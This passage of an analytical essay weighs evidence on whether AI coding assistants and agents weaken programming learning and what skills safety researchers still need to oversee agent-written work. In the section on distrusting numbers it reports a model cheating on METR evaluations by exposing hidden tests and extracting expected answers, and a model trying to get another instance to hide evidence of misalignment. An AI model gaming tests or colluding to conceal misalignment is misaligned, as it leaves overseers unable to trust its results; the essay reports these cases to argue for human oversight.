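The recall quiz is also an imperfect measure of skill because it mixed general programming questions with questions about the students' own solutions. Students who pasted an answer would struggle to remember it, even if they could write the code themselves. Bergh and Vassar didn't ask the students to write a new program unaided, which would have tested skill more directly.

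The study also couldn't separate the effect of ChatGPT from the effect of time. The unassisted group spent 50% longer on the programs and nearly twice as long on the hardest one, so they may have remembered more simply because they had looked at the code for longer. Of the 29 assisted students, 15 pasted in the task and accepted the answer, while 14 wrote their own code and used ChatGPT only to check or debug it. The published recall scores combine all 29, so the average may hide a large loss in one group and a small one in the other.

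One student tried to use ChatGPT as a tutor, asking it to reply with questions and hints instead of solutions. The conversation was circular and contradictory, and the student ran out of time on the second problem. This is one case with an old model, but it shows that asking a chatbot to tutor doesn't guarantee that it will teach well.

Not every trial with beginners finds a loss in learning. Bergh and Vassar cite one of the earliest, on introductory Python, in which AI assistance raised coding performance and made no significant difference to retention immediately afterward or a week later.

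### The exam rules matter

*A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (Maier, Gunzenhäuser et al., 2026) combined the results of earlier studies of programming. Its search ended in December 2025, before either of the trials above came out. Ten of the studies, with 1,069 participants in total, compared exam results after people had learned with or without AI. Across all ten, AI made no reliable difference, but separating the studies by whether students could use AI in the exam changed the result.

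| Exam | Studies | Effect on scores, in standard deviations | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI allowed | 7 | −0.06 | −0.36 to 0.24 |
| AI allowed for the group that learned with it | 3 | 0.76 | 0.24 to 1.28 |
| All | 10 | 0.14 | −0.18 to 0.47 |

The gain of 0.76 is large, but it measures the combined performance of the student and the assistant. If only one group of ARENA participants could ask an assistant to write causal attention during the final test, that group would score higher regardless of what either group had learned.

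The −0.06 is harder to interpret. Its interval runs from a moderate loss to a small gain, so it doesn't show that assistance harms learning. It also averages very different studies. Most of the ten weren't randomised experiments, the participants ranged from middle-school pupils to undergraduates, and some courses lasted more than ten weeks. Students in a course meet the same idea in lectures, homework and revision, so an assistant that does one exercise for them may not reduce their learning much. Shen and Tamkin's participants worked with Trio once and took a quiz straight afterwards. A bootcamp is somewhere in between, since its participants implement attention once and then use it for weeks.

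### What students do over years

Short trials can't show how constant access to an assistant affects learning. In *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026) studied this using ten years of records from ALEKS, an online mathematics platform. They compared word problems, which a student can paste into a chatbot, with problems that require reading and adjusting a graph on the screen, which were hard to give to a chatbot. Before ChatGPT's release, the time students spent on the two kinds of problem rose and fell roughly together. Over the eleven quarters after it, the time college students spent learning to solve word problems fell by 27 per cent relative to the time they spent on graph problems.

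The shift disappeared in placement tests that students took under supervision, which suggests that they hadn't simply become faster. Those tests also included some randomly chosen questions on material the students had covered. On these questions, the odds of a correct answer on word problems fell by about 25 per cent relative to graph problems. If students had previously got 60 per cent of the word problems right, that would take them to about 53 per cent. In unsupervised tests, the same comparison showed a large increase.

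This evidence comes from mathematics, not code, and the researchers inferred AI use from the pattern without observing it. The estimate for recall also rests on only 6,698 answers, and its interval runs from a 44 per cent reduction in the odds to a 2 per cent reduction. Still, it is useful evidence on whether ordinary students, left to themselves, use the tool in ways that help them learn, which the hour-long trials can't test. On the whole, they seem to have used it to save time instead.

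Rismanchian and colleagues also cite a 2025 experiment by Bastani and colleagues, which found the same reversal among about 1,000 students in a single semester. Students who had plain GPT-4 during mathematics practice did 48 per cent better on the practice problems but 17 per cent worse on the exam that followed, which they took without it.

### When assistance helped

*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) reports the opposite result with an ordinary chatbot. The study gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay on the topic. Half could use AI, and most of those who did used ChatGPT. Everyone then took a test without AI, and about a week later they took another test and wrote a second essay, again without AI.

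Students allowed to use AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher on the first test than the others, who averaged 56.3 per cent. A week later they were still 3.9 points ahead, though that difference was only marginally significant (p = 0.068). Some of the first gain may come from cheating, because students in the AI group were more likely to break the rules during the first test, though nobody did so in the second session. When Contractor and Reyes left out everyone who admitted breaking the rules, the effect on the first test fell from 0.28 standard deviations to 0.15.

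How students used the AI seems to have mattered here too. Of those who used it, 61 per cent only had it work with them, mainly by explaining things, 9 per cent only had it do the work, and most of the rest did both. The small group that only had it do the work handed in by far the best-rated essays on the first day. A week later, writing unaided, they had lost that advantage. Their test scores were also lower than those of students who had never had AI, though the group was so small that this could be chance. As in Shen and Tamkin's trial, the students chose for themselves how to use the AI.

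Students who had worked without AI guessed that it would have raised their scores on the second test by 25.5 points, far more than the 3.9 points the experiment found. Students who had been allowed to use AI guessed more accurately, at 3.0 points.

Researchers can avoid the problem that people choose how to use the tool by randomly steering them towards one way of using it. Contractor and Reyes found six experiments that do this and compare the steered learners' later test scores with those of learners who had the same AI without the steering.

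| How the researchers steered learners | Later test scores, compared with the same AI used freely |
|---|---|
| A tutoring prompt that gives hints and withholds answers (Bastani and colleagues) | 0.18 standard deviations higher |
| A structured sequence of prompts | 0.78 higher |
| A requirement to take notes | 0.13 to 0.14 higher |
| Written guidance, first trial | 0.22 higher |
| Written guidance, second trial | No gain, although students pasted in fewer questions |
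| A tutor with built-in support | No detectable difference |

Four out of six is decent evidence that how people use AI affects what they learn, because people were randomly assigned to different ways of using it. The gains are mostly small, though, and are measured against another way of using AI. Students with Bastani's tutor did better than students with plain GPT-4, who had lost ground, so we can't tell from the 0.18 gain alone whether the tutor left students better off than having no AI.

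Contractor and Reyes also averaged 14 experiments on AI and learning, excluding their own, and found a gain of 0.19 standard deviations (interval 0.08 to 0.29). Maier's estimate was −0.06, but the two intervals overlap between 0.08 and 0.24. The wider literature covers many subjects, and many of its experiments test tutors customised for teaching. Maier's studies are all about programming, where an assistant can provide a complete, working answer.

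### A tutor that withholds answers can also fail

A trial by the AI Cosmos Team at Tsinghua University, reported in *AI Cosmos* (2026), casts some doubt on whether an assistant can support learning just by refusing to write the solution. The team compared three versions of the same language model as aids for learning competitive programming. The first was an ordinary chatbot. The second was instructed to act as a teacher and not supply complete solutions. The third, the team's own system, had the same restriction but also gave students a place to write, run and debug code alongside the conversation.

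A week after the last training session, 54 students attempted two new problems that required variations on what they had practised. The two experts who wrote the problems also graded the code on whether it implemented the intended algorithm, without knowing which version each student had used.

| Version | Students | Average score | Students who mastered both problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 17 | 61.5 | 3 |
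| Teacher that withholds solutions | 18 | 49.8 | 2 |
| Withholds solutions, with a place to run code | 19 | 68.0 | 7 |

The differences in average score could easily be due to chance (p = 0.20). Students with the full system mastered significantly more of the problems than students with the teacher version, but that was one of many comparisons. The team was also testing its own product, the analysis included only 54 of the 140 people it recruited, and no group learned without AI. The scores measure independent skill only to the extent that students did the final problems without help.

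The teacher version's low score still matters, since it matches the experience of the student in Sydney whose tutor went in circles. When a tutor withholds the answer, a beginner is left with only a conversation about code. If they can run the code, they can check what the tutor says, as they already can in a course notebook with tests.

In a companion trial on law exam preparation, 111 students used the same three kinds of assistant. Those with the team's system gained 22.8 points, compared with 15.7 for the ordinary chatbot (p = 0.018) and 18.5 for the teacher version. Four weeks later, the team retested 18 students from each group and found no significant difference.

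### Why the results differ

The easiest trials to compare are the three that tested an ordinary chatbot against no chatbot and published how much time people spent.

| Trial | What participants had to do | Time on the task | Later test without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and Tamkin | Finish two programs as fast as possible, for a flat fee | About the same, but the AI group spent less of it coding | About 17 points lower with AI |
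| Bergh and Vassar | Complete three programs within 30 minutes | A third less with AI | 12 points lower with AI, 13 after two days |
| Contractor and Reyes | Learn a topic, with prizes that depended partly on test scores | The same | 7 points higher with AI, 4 after a week |

Time explains part of the difference. People who finish early with AI and then leave spend less time with the material. Contractor and Reyes gave both groups 35 minutes, and most students used nearly all of it. Those with AI moved some of their effort from writing to reading and searching. Contractor and Reyes also describe a study of Chinese secondary students in which the loss in exam scores was concentrated among the pupils who finished their homework fastest. Pupils who used AI but spent as much time on homework as the others got the same scores.

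But time can't be the whole explanation, because Shen and Tamkin's two groups took about equally long. Their participants had a reason to finish quickly and no reason to learn Trio, which they might never use again. Contractor and Reyes told students that the task was to learn, and paid them partly by results. A bootcamp participant who gave up five weeks to be there is closer to Contractor and Reyes's students, at least on the first day, but may become more like Shen and Tamkin's participants when a project week is about to start and notebooks are still unfinished.

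The type of skill matters as well. Contractor and Reyes tested facts and concepts, and a chatbot that explains how carbon capture works is teaching what the test covers. Shen and Tamkin tested, among other things, whether people could find bugs, and an assistant that writes correct code leaves no bugs to practise on. An assistant seems to do the most harm when it takes over the step that the learner came to practise. In the attention exercise, an assistant that explains why the mask uses minus infinity still leaves the learner to put the mask in the right place, while one that fills in the function leaves nothing to do. Help with installing libraries or with an obscure array command, which took up much of one beginner's time in building GPT-2, probably does little harm.

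Experience may matter too. Contractor and Reyes mention a study of patent lawyers in which an AI drafting assistant improved the later unaided work of senior lawyers but not junior ones. If programmers respond similarly, someone who has already built a transformer could learn from watching an assistant build another, while a beginner might not know what to look at.

### From an hour to a bootcamp

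None of these trials lasted long enough to show what five weeks of assisted practice would do. Shen and Tamkin gave their quiz within minutes, Bergh and Vassar retested after two days, and Contractor and Reyes after a week. A gap of 17 points could close once people have used a library for a month, because they will keep meeting the ideas they skipped. It could also grow, if someone who didn't understand the causal mask in week one then delegates everything built on it. The ALEKS records give some support to the second possibility.

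People without AI in these trials had web search and instructions, whereas an ARENA participant without AI has a programming partner and a teaching assistant, who may also point straight at the bug. Shen and Tamkin didn't compare AI with human help, so it isn't clear that a learner loses more by asking a chatbot for the fix than by asking another person. A good teaching assistant, though, will usually ask what the learner has tried and notice if they keep coming back.

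Finally, the trials used GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, which are now old. Newer models are better at both explaining and coding, and they probably go in circles less often when helping a beginner with a C program. But the assistant in Shen and Tamkin's trial could already write both programs correctly, so a weak assistant doesn't explain why the people who used it did badly.

### Would agents make the loss larger?

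An agent does more than the assistants in these trials. It runs the code, reads the errors and fixes them until the task is done. Shen and Tamkin expect people to learn even less with an agent, although they didn't test this. They point out that participants with the chatbot spent up to 11 minutes in total writing questions, and that working out what to ask may have taught them something. Someone using an agent may need to write only one instruction.

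The data give some support to the idea that coding agents would harm learning more than the assistant used in the study. An agent automates something close to the lowest-scoring pattern, repeated debugging, in which people passed problems to the assistant until the program worked. It also removes most of the error messages from which the unassisted group seems to have learned so much. The four people who delegated everything scored 39 per cent, 28 points below the average for people with no assistant, compared with a gap of 17 points for the assisted group as a whole.

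On the other hand, an agent probably makes little difference to how much someone learns if they would otherwise have asked a chatbot for the whole program and pasted it in. They would have skipped the exercise anyway, and the agent only saves them the pasting. That manual work doesn't seem to teach much, since people who copied the code out by hand learned no more than people who pasted it.

The larger risk is that more people delegate. In the trial, half of the assisted group fell into the higher-scoring patterns. If agents moved half of those people into the lower-scoring patterns, and the average score for each set of patterns stayed the same, the group's average would drop from about 51 per cent to 42. This assumes that the patterns caused the scores, which the trial can't show, so the drop is better treated as a rough upper estimate. The direction still seems right to me, judging by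 how the tools work. With a chatbot, seven people wrote their own code and asked only about concepts, which is less natural when an agent is already editing the file.

Bootcamp exercises are unusually easy to hand over to an AI agent. The function outlines and tests that help a learner are also close to ideal for an agent, which can keep trying until every test passes. An agent could complete the GPT-2 exercise, load the published parameters and confirm that the outputs match, leaving the learner with a correct model but no experience of fixing a tensor shape error. An open-ended research project gives the agent fewer outlines and tests to work from, so the learner would have to make more of the decisions.

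Agents could also help learning if people spent the saved time on something useful. Some ARENA participants get through only about half of the interpretability material, and an agent that wrote the routine code might let them reach the experiments in the second half. It is uncertain how much time this would save. In Maier's meta-analysis, AI assistance raised programmers' productivity by 0.73 standard deviations in laboratory tasks but by only 0.01 in open-source projects. The ALEKS students also had time to spare, and they don't seem to have used it to learn more mathematics.

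## Does a safety researcher need to be able to write code that an assistant can write?

The trials of AI assistants tested what people could do after the assistant was taken away, but researchers at the companies that build the most advanced models almost always have an assistant. Agents write most of the code there, so a researcher no longer has to write a transformer by hand to get one. People still have to judge what the agents produce, and it is less clear whether someone who couldn't have written the code can do that.

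### What agents could do by autumn 2026

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. That figure counts lines that went into production. Anthropic's leaders have also given a figure of 90 per cent or more that includes scripts and experimental code, which are closer to what a safety researcher writes. The share is lower for most programmers. In January, Fortune (2026) cited a study in *Science* estimating that AI wrote about 29 per cent of Python functions on GitHub in the United States.

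Line counts show that people have mostly stopped typing code, but they are weak evidence of how good the code is. Anthropic has better evidence from a test it gives each new model. The model receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make it faster while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. Bootcamp participants learn to write this kind of training code.

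Agents have done some safety research too. In April 2026, Anthropic gave several agents the open problem of whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. On a scale where 0 is the weak supervisor's own performance and 100 is that of the strong model trained on correct answers, two human researchers reached about 23 in a week. The agents reached 97, using 800 combined hours of work and about $18,000 of computing. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

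In September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had an automated "research intern". The system carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In the previous six months, people still intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. OpenAI doesn't report what the interventions were, so they could have been anything from spotting a bug to telling the agent to try again.

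Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on a less well-defined task. They took the research questions from two papers under submission to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and not yet public. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 got six days, $3,000 of credit for using the model, and access to graphics chips and the web. The original authors then graded the agent's paper as if reviewing it for the conference.

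The agents managed all of the engineering. They ran hundreds of experiments, repaired rented machines that kept crashing, and wrote code that reproduced their results. Nine of the 11 collaborators who answered a survey question about this beforehand expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. But the authors rejected both papers, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1. The agents had dropped their most ambitious ideas after quick tests on small, hand-picked or synthetic datasets. One agent looked for a few possible signs inside a model that its input data had changed in character, found none, and concluded that no such signs existed.

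These were only two papers, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. A repeat of one experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol went wrong in much the same ways, though newer models may do better. I put more weight on the kind of mistake than on the scores. Someone whose only training was coding GPT-2 by hand would have no special ability to notice that a dataset was too small to support a negative result.

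### Someone has to distrust the number

Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that their agents had hidden or misreported anything, but METR (2026) did find cheating when it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June. METR was estimating the model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, that a model completes half the time. It detected more cheating from GPT-5.6 Sol than from any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. In one task the model put code in its trial submissions that revealed the hidden tests, and in another it extracted source code that contained the expected answer.

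| How METR counts a cheating attempt | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure (its usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure |

A small example shows how the counting rule can matter this much. Suppose a model attempts ten tasks that take people 20 hours each, and it solves four honestly, cheats on four and fails two. Its success rate is 40 per cent if cheating counts as failure, 67 per cent if the evaluator discards the runs with cheating, and 80 per cent if cheating counts as success. Its time horizon is below 20 hours under the first rule and above 20 hours under the other two. METR doesn't consider any of its three estimates robust.

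This is strong evidence that somebody has to ask how a model got its score. It is much weaker evidence that safety researchers should write neural networks by hand, because deciding what counts as cheating requires knowing what each task was meant to measure, and writing a backpropagation engine doesn't teach that.

Knowledge of the network matters more when the score comes from training. Suppose a researcher asks an agent to speed up GPT-2's attention code, and accepts any version whose loss after 1,000 steps is no higher than the original's. If the agent accidentally left out the causal mask, the new code would pass easily. A reviewer would need to know roughly how low the loss should be to see that this one was too low.

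Reviewers also have less time to check each change. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows a software company whose chief technology officer told its engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI within a year. By April 2026, the company labelled about 90 per cent of its pull requests (proposed code changes that a colleague normally reviews) as AI-written. It had 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, but only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them.

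| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review that included a written comment | 39% | 21% |

If the growth and the percentages start from about the same date, the number of pull requests that no person reviewed grew about ninefold.

Nothing obvious broke as a result. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly, and engineers didn't seem to be spending more of their time fixing what AI had written. This is good evidence for the other side, and He and colleagues treat it as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, though they note that these measures miss defects that haven't come to light. I think this makes the result less reassuring for researchers, because customers complain when a product feature stops working, but there may be nobody in a position to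 complain about a faulty evaluation.

### Reasons to leave the details to the machine

Programmers once wrote a lot of assembly language, a readable form of the processor's own instructions. Compilers, which translate more convenient languages into those instructions, took over nearly all of that work. Most people who write Python today couldn't write assembly and manage fine without it. Perhaps attention layers are going the same way, and writing one by hand will seem old-fashioned to a researcher in 2030.

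A coding assistant is like a compiler in that it saves typing, but a compiler's input determines what the program must compute, while a request in English leaves much of that open. For example, "Fine-tune the student on the teacher's numbers" doesn't specify whether the loss should also cover the instruction that made the teacher love owls, and in that experiment the choice could determine whether there was a finding. Senior researchers have often made vague requests of junior colleagues without reading their code, but they could rely on the colleague to understand the details and answer for them later. Until people can rely on agents in the same way, somebody on the project needs to know which details to ask about.

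AI reviewers might also take over that job. Anthropic now has Claude read every proposed change to its code before anyone can merge it. The company estimates that this would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, all of which its engineers had missed. AI reviewers were also fairly perceptive in Kirgis's experiments. The agents' own reviewer never accepted a draft in about fifteen rounds, and it raised many of the objections that the human authors raised later. But it listed the fatal problems alongside trivial ones, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats.

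AI review is well worth having, and it would probably be a mistake to insist that a person could do better alone, but it still missed two-thirds of Anthropic's bugs. Safety researchers also have more reason for caution than most programmers because the reviewer may be the same kind of system they are trying to check. A second copy of a model is a poor choice as the only check on the first. METR mentions that the incidents OpenAI reported to it included attempts to get another instance of the model to conceal evidence of misalignment.

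Code reviewers still do some of the work themselves. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports a survey in which 79 per cent of developers used AI to understand a pull request or guide their review, and 89 per cent checked whether AI comments on the pull requests they reviewed were valid. To check an AI's comment about a causal mask, the reviewer has to know what a causal mask does.

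I find the objection about the speed of progress harder to answer. Anthropic reports that the length of task AI models can complete reliably has been doubling about every four months. Claude's success rate on the company's most open-ended coding tasks rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76 per cent in May 2026, though another copy of Claude judged the results. Anyone who starts learning to debug training code now could reasonably worry that agents will be better at it before the skill has been useful enough to justify the time spent learning it.

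Suppose the from-scratch exercises take roughly 80 hours, and one experiment ruined by a silent error wastes 160 hours of a researcher's time. The exercises then save as much time as they take if they prevent half a ruined experiment on average. If the skill stays useful for three years, that means preventing one every six years, which seems easy to achieve for anyone who trains models regularly. If agents make the skill useless after six months, it means preventing one a year. That is conceivable, since Rahtz lost a couple of months to a single missing normalisation step, but it's a lot to expect from two weeks' practice. For someone who never trains a model, the exercises don't save enough time in either case.

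The other uses of those 80 hours also lose value. Knowledge of a particular coding agent's quirks may be out of date within months, whereas the arithmetic of attention in GPT-2 is still a decent guide to newer language models. If agents soon do all of the research, including the judging, what a newcomer studied will hardly matter.

### Hiring tests that a model can pass

Employers have had to decide which human skills they still pay for. In *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations* (January 2026), Hume, who leads work on making Anthropic's code run faster, described his attempts to keep one of the company's hiring tests useful. Since early 2024, more than 1,000 applicants had taken his take-home test, which asked them to speed up a program on a simulated chip. The test didn't involve neural networks, and applicants could use AI because they would use it on the job.

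By May 2025, more than half of the applicants would have scored better by giving the whole task to Claude. Claude Opus 4 then beat almost everyone within the four-hour limit. Hume found where Opus 4 began to struggle, started a second version from that point, and cut the limit to two hours. That version worked for several months, until Claude Opus 4.5 met the passing threshold in under an hour.

At that point Opus 4.5 stopped because it had concluded that the chip couldn't move data fast enough for any further gain. Most people reach the same conclusion. Hume knew of faster solutions, so he told Claude how many clock cycles (the chip's basic unit of time) a good solution needed. Claude reasoned for a while and found the trick. By the end of the two hours it had matched the best score any person had achieved in that time. Hume wrote none of the code, but he helped by knowing what a good result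 looked like.

Some of his colleagues suggested banning AI. He rejected the idea, partly because a ban is hard to enforce and partly because people still play a vital role in the work. Others wanted to hire only applicants who could do much better than Claude did alone. But applicants typically spent half of the two hours reading the problem, so they would always be trying to catch up with Claude. He built a new test from a real problem he had once solved at work, and Claude solved that too.

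Hume settled on a version made up of puzzles in a tiny, awkward instruction set that resembles nothing in the job. He deliberately left out debugging tools. Applicants can add print statements or have a model build them a debugger, and he assesses that choice too. Early scores agreed well with the quality of applicants' past work. Hume regrets losing the realism, and he notes that people still beat Claude on the original test when they have unlimited time.

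Elicit's *Engineering interviews in the era of agents* describes a similar experience at a smaller employer. Opus 4.5 more or less solved Elicit's new take-home challenge in one attempt, and current coding tools could finish most of its two-year-old interview tasks in minutes. Elicit now considers reviewing AI-written code an important skill and says its absence is easy to notice.

These are tests for engineers, and Hume's selects for an unusual speciality. They show that a finished program is no longer good evidence that the applicant understands it, but not that hand-coding has become worthless, since fast, fluent programmers may still do better on the new puzzles. Hume says his team's work is now mostly tough debugging, designing systems, finding out why things are slow, working out how to verify that the systems are correct, and simplifying Claude's code. He finds these skills very hard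 to test in a couple of hours.

### Writing, debugging and knowing what to expect

"Being able to code" covers at least three abilities, and automation affects them differently.

| Ability | Example | Does building from scratch train it? | How far have agents taken it over? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code fluently | Producing a causal attention layer in an empty file | Yes, directly | Almost completely for standard components |
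| Reading and debugging | Seeing that a program applies the mask after the softmax | Partly, since supplied tests often point to the fault | A long way, once somebody knows there is a fault |
| Predicting a correct run | Knowing that an untrained GPT-2 should have a loss near 10.8 | Yes, if learners make predictions and check them | Least |

Karpathy's reports on his own habits show how quickly the ability to write code by hand lost its practical value. In October 2025 he released nanochat, a small kit for training a chatbot, and he wrote almost all of its roughly 8,000 lines by hand. He had tried agents and found them "net unhelpful", as Gizmodo reported. By January 2026 he was programming mostly in English. He told his followers that agents had crossed a threshold in December and that his ability to write code by hand was slowly atrophying, according to The Decoder. Fortune (2026) reported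 in March that he had typed hardly a line of code since December. In between, he published microgpt, so he evidently still thought that a small language model was worth reading line by line.

He didn't expect the atrophy to make him a bad reviewer, because he regards writing code and judging it as different abilities. In *The 80% Problem in Agentic Coding*, the blogger addyo partly agrees, but warns that reviewers eventually start approving code without properly checking it. Both are describing people who wrote code for years and then stopped. Their judgement may well outlast their fluency, but that wouldn't show whether a newcomer can acquire the judgement without ever having written much code.

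Some indirect evidence suggests that newcomers can't easily skip this stage. He and colleagues cite research in which the ability to evaluate and debug AI output was concentrated among experienced developers, and access to AI widened the gap. Shen and Tamkin's unassisted group had its largest lead over the other groups on debugging questions. But the experienced developers had worked for years, and Shen and Tamkin's participants practised and took the quiz on the same small library. None of this research tests whether two weeks of writing transformers helps someone find a mistake in training code that an agent wrote.

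Agents are also taking over some of the debugging. OpenAI says they excel at troubleshooting its research infrastructure. Fewer researchers now attend the meetings where colleagues helped them with broken experiments, and one team has stopped holding these sessions. Anthropic describes an upgrade that began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude traced the problem to one obscure setting in about two hours, a task that would normally have taken a person two or three days. In cases like these, people already know that something is wrong, but with a silent error, somebody has to become suspicious before they can ask an agent to investigate.

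That suspicion comes from the third ability. Suppose an agent reports that a small language model has reached a loss of 0.02 on text it wasn't trained on. The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gives each correct token, so 0.02 means the model typically gave the right next token a probability of about 98 per cent. People's choice of words isn't that predictable. Either the mask is missing or the test text was in the training data, and a researcher can tell this from the loss without opening the code.

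Building a model from scratch is a good way to learn what numbers to expect, provided the learner guesses them before running the program. Someone who trains twenty small models with a library and studies each loss curve will also learn what a normal curve looks like, and may see more strange cases than someone who spends the same week on tensor shapes. I would still expect the person who wrote the layers to work out the cause of a strange result faster, because they know what could produce it.

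AI models are also getting better at judging what to do next in research. Anthropic took 129 moments from research sessions in which a researcher had followed an unhelpful direction, and asked its models what they would have done. Its best model in April 2026 made a better suggestion than the researcher 64 per cent of the time, up from 51 per cent for the best model the previous November. On 127 other moments, when the researcher had made a strong choice, the models did better only about 20 per cent of the time. Another copy of Claude judged the suggestions in both cases, so the exact figures are somewhat doubtful. People with good judgement still seem to have an advantage, but I wouldn't plan a career on the assumption that it will last.

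For now, a researcher who runs experiments on models probably doesn't need to write attention code fluently, but does need to understand attention well enough to say what a correct run should look like. Writing it once is a reasonable way to gain that understanding. For a policy researcher, or someone who tests models through a company's public interface, I don't think the need for oversight adds much to the case for these exercises.

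Not everyone on a team needs to understand the work in the same depth. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes that independent auditors pick a piece of work at an AI company and question the people responsible for it. If they couldn't explain it without AI help, work on it would stop until they could. The proposal responds to remarks like that of OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who said he barely looks at raw code any more. Nobody would have to write code in an audit. The team would have to understand the design and the implementation's behavior thoroughly, and the results well, but wouldn't have to explain why the trained model behaves as it does.

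Bodkin and colleagues haven't tested this, and an audit could easily become a formality in which people memorise a summary that Claude wrote. A good auditor could get round that by asking how the loss would have changed if the team had made a different choice. The standard applies to the group, so a team of five could pass with one person who understands the training code in detail. A researcher working alone with agents would have to understand it themselves.

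## How should a learner divide practice between hand-written and AI-written code?

University teachers have had to set rules on AI-written code for whole classes, and the rules differ mainly because the courses have different aims. None of the four courses below trains safety researchers, but one has students build a language model from scratch, which makes it the closest university counterpart to a bootcamp.

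### What four courses allow

In Stanford's CS336, students write a tokenizer, a transformer and an optimiser, train a small language model, and go on to data cleaning and reinforcement learning. They get little starter code and write at least ten times as much code as in other classes. For the spring 2026 edition, Stanford let students ask a chatbot low-level programming questions or high-level questions about language models, but not have it solve an assignment. It also urged them to switch off AI autocomplete, which suggests the next lines as they type, because staff had found it "much harder to engage deeply with the content" with autocomplete on. This is the staff's impression rather than a measurement, but it is plausible, because autocomplete can supply the causal mask before a student has thought about where it belongs.

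The course had the same rule a year earlier (Stanford, 2025). In 2026 it added *AI Agent Guidelines for CS336* (Stanford, 2026), which tells coding agents to behave like teaching assistants. They may explain concepts and error messages, comment on a student's code in general terms and suggest checks, but they may not write any Python or pseudocode, edit the student's files or run commands.

The guidelines include sample conversations. In one, a student says that their causal mask seems wrong. The agent asks what they have tried, then suggests checking whether the mask is applied before the softmax, whether its shape fits the scores, and whether masked positions get a very negative number instead of zero. This is a generous hint because the list probably contains the mistake, but the student still has to find it by printing the scores for a three-token text. In another, a student asks how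 to speed up a tokenizer whose running time grows with the square of the number of tokens, and the agent mistakenly asks about GPUs and the time they spend exchanging data. Those questions would help with a slow training run on several GPUs, but they would mislead this student.

Students can also delete the instructions or use another assistant, so the rule depends on their cooperation. The staff don't seem to object to agents in general. One of their last guest lecturers was Daniel Selsam, the OpenAI researcher who said he barely looks at raw code any more.

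Teachers of a spring 2025 Northeastern University course on software built around language models wanted students to learn both to write such software and to write code with AI. In the course's *Policies*, they promise to mark the parts of each assignment where students may use a model to help write code, and tell them to turn off Copilot, an autocomplete tool, for the rest. They also quote a social media post telling learners to "Crash your program. It's mandatory." Shen and Tamkin offered a similar explanation of their trial a year later, that people learn from the errors they have to fix.

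A software engineering course at the same university relaxes its AI rules as students progress. Bhutta and Wand (2026), in *Policy on use of AI*, forbid AI tools in the first two numbered assignments and in activities. The ban covers autocomplete and asking AI where something is in their own code, but students may use a chatbot for learning where they would otherwise have searched the web. A draft policy allows AI in the next assignment and the team project. Students must answer for everything they submit, staff may question them about it in person, and those who repeatedly say "I don't know, it's what the AI produced" will fail the course.

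Bhutta and Wand also warn that models are generally bad at debugging code they haven't seen. That warning looks out of date, given how quickly Claude traced the fault behind Anthropic's crashing training jobs. The oral check is still a good idea because it tests the student's understanding of the code, not the AI's.

UT Austin's *CS 356* (2026), a computer networking course running this autumn, goes furthest by letting an agent write all the code. Students submit programs that control the switches in a simulated network. In the later assignments, each team runs its own network inside a shared simulated internet, and simulated customers choose the network with the best performance for the cost, so a strategy that every team's agent suggests is unlikely to win. In the quizzes, students predict what their own program will do in a given situation, such as a failed connection, without having to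 remember the code line by line. The staff then compare the prediction with the program's real behaviour.

The competition wouldn't transfer well to a GPT-2 exercise, which has one right answer that agents can already produce. The quiz would transfer well. For example, a teacher could ask learners what would happen to their model if they deleted the causal mask. ARENA doesn't appear to have published comparable rules on AI assistants, although its participants have asked for teaching on agentic coding.

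Learners can also make this kind of division within a single exercise. Mayr (2026), in *Knowledge Markers*, proposes that teachers label each part of a programming course by whether it mainly teaches writing code, understanding why it works, or planning, debugging and verifying it. For the causal mask, that means writing the line, explaining why it uses minus infinity, and testing that later words don't affect earlier predictions. Mayr thinks AI can speed up the writing more safely than the other two. Mayr presents this as a design and doesn't claim that it has improved anyone's learning.

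### Advice from researchers and from Solveit

Researchers who supervise newcomers tend to be keener on AI tools than universities are. In September 2025, one interpretability researcher advised newcomers to spend at most a month on the basics, including writing a simple transformer, then two to four weeks on throwaway projects of one to five days each, before moving on to sprints of a week or two. For exercises like ARENA's, the researcher recommended using a chatbot in a browser, only as a tutor, and never pasting its code, but thought it was a mistake to avoid AI coding tools in research.

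That advice came before the improvement in agents that Karpathy noticed in December 2025, so its preference for an AI code editor over an autonomous agent is probably out of date. The researcher's other suggestion has aged better: if AI wrote most of a key experiment, implement it again by hand before writing up the result. A second version that shares no code with the first can expose a silent error in either, but only someone who can write the experiment without AI can produce it.

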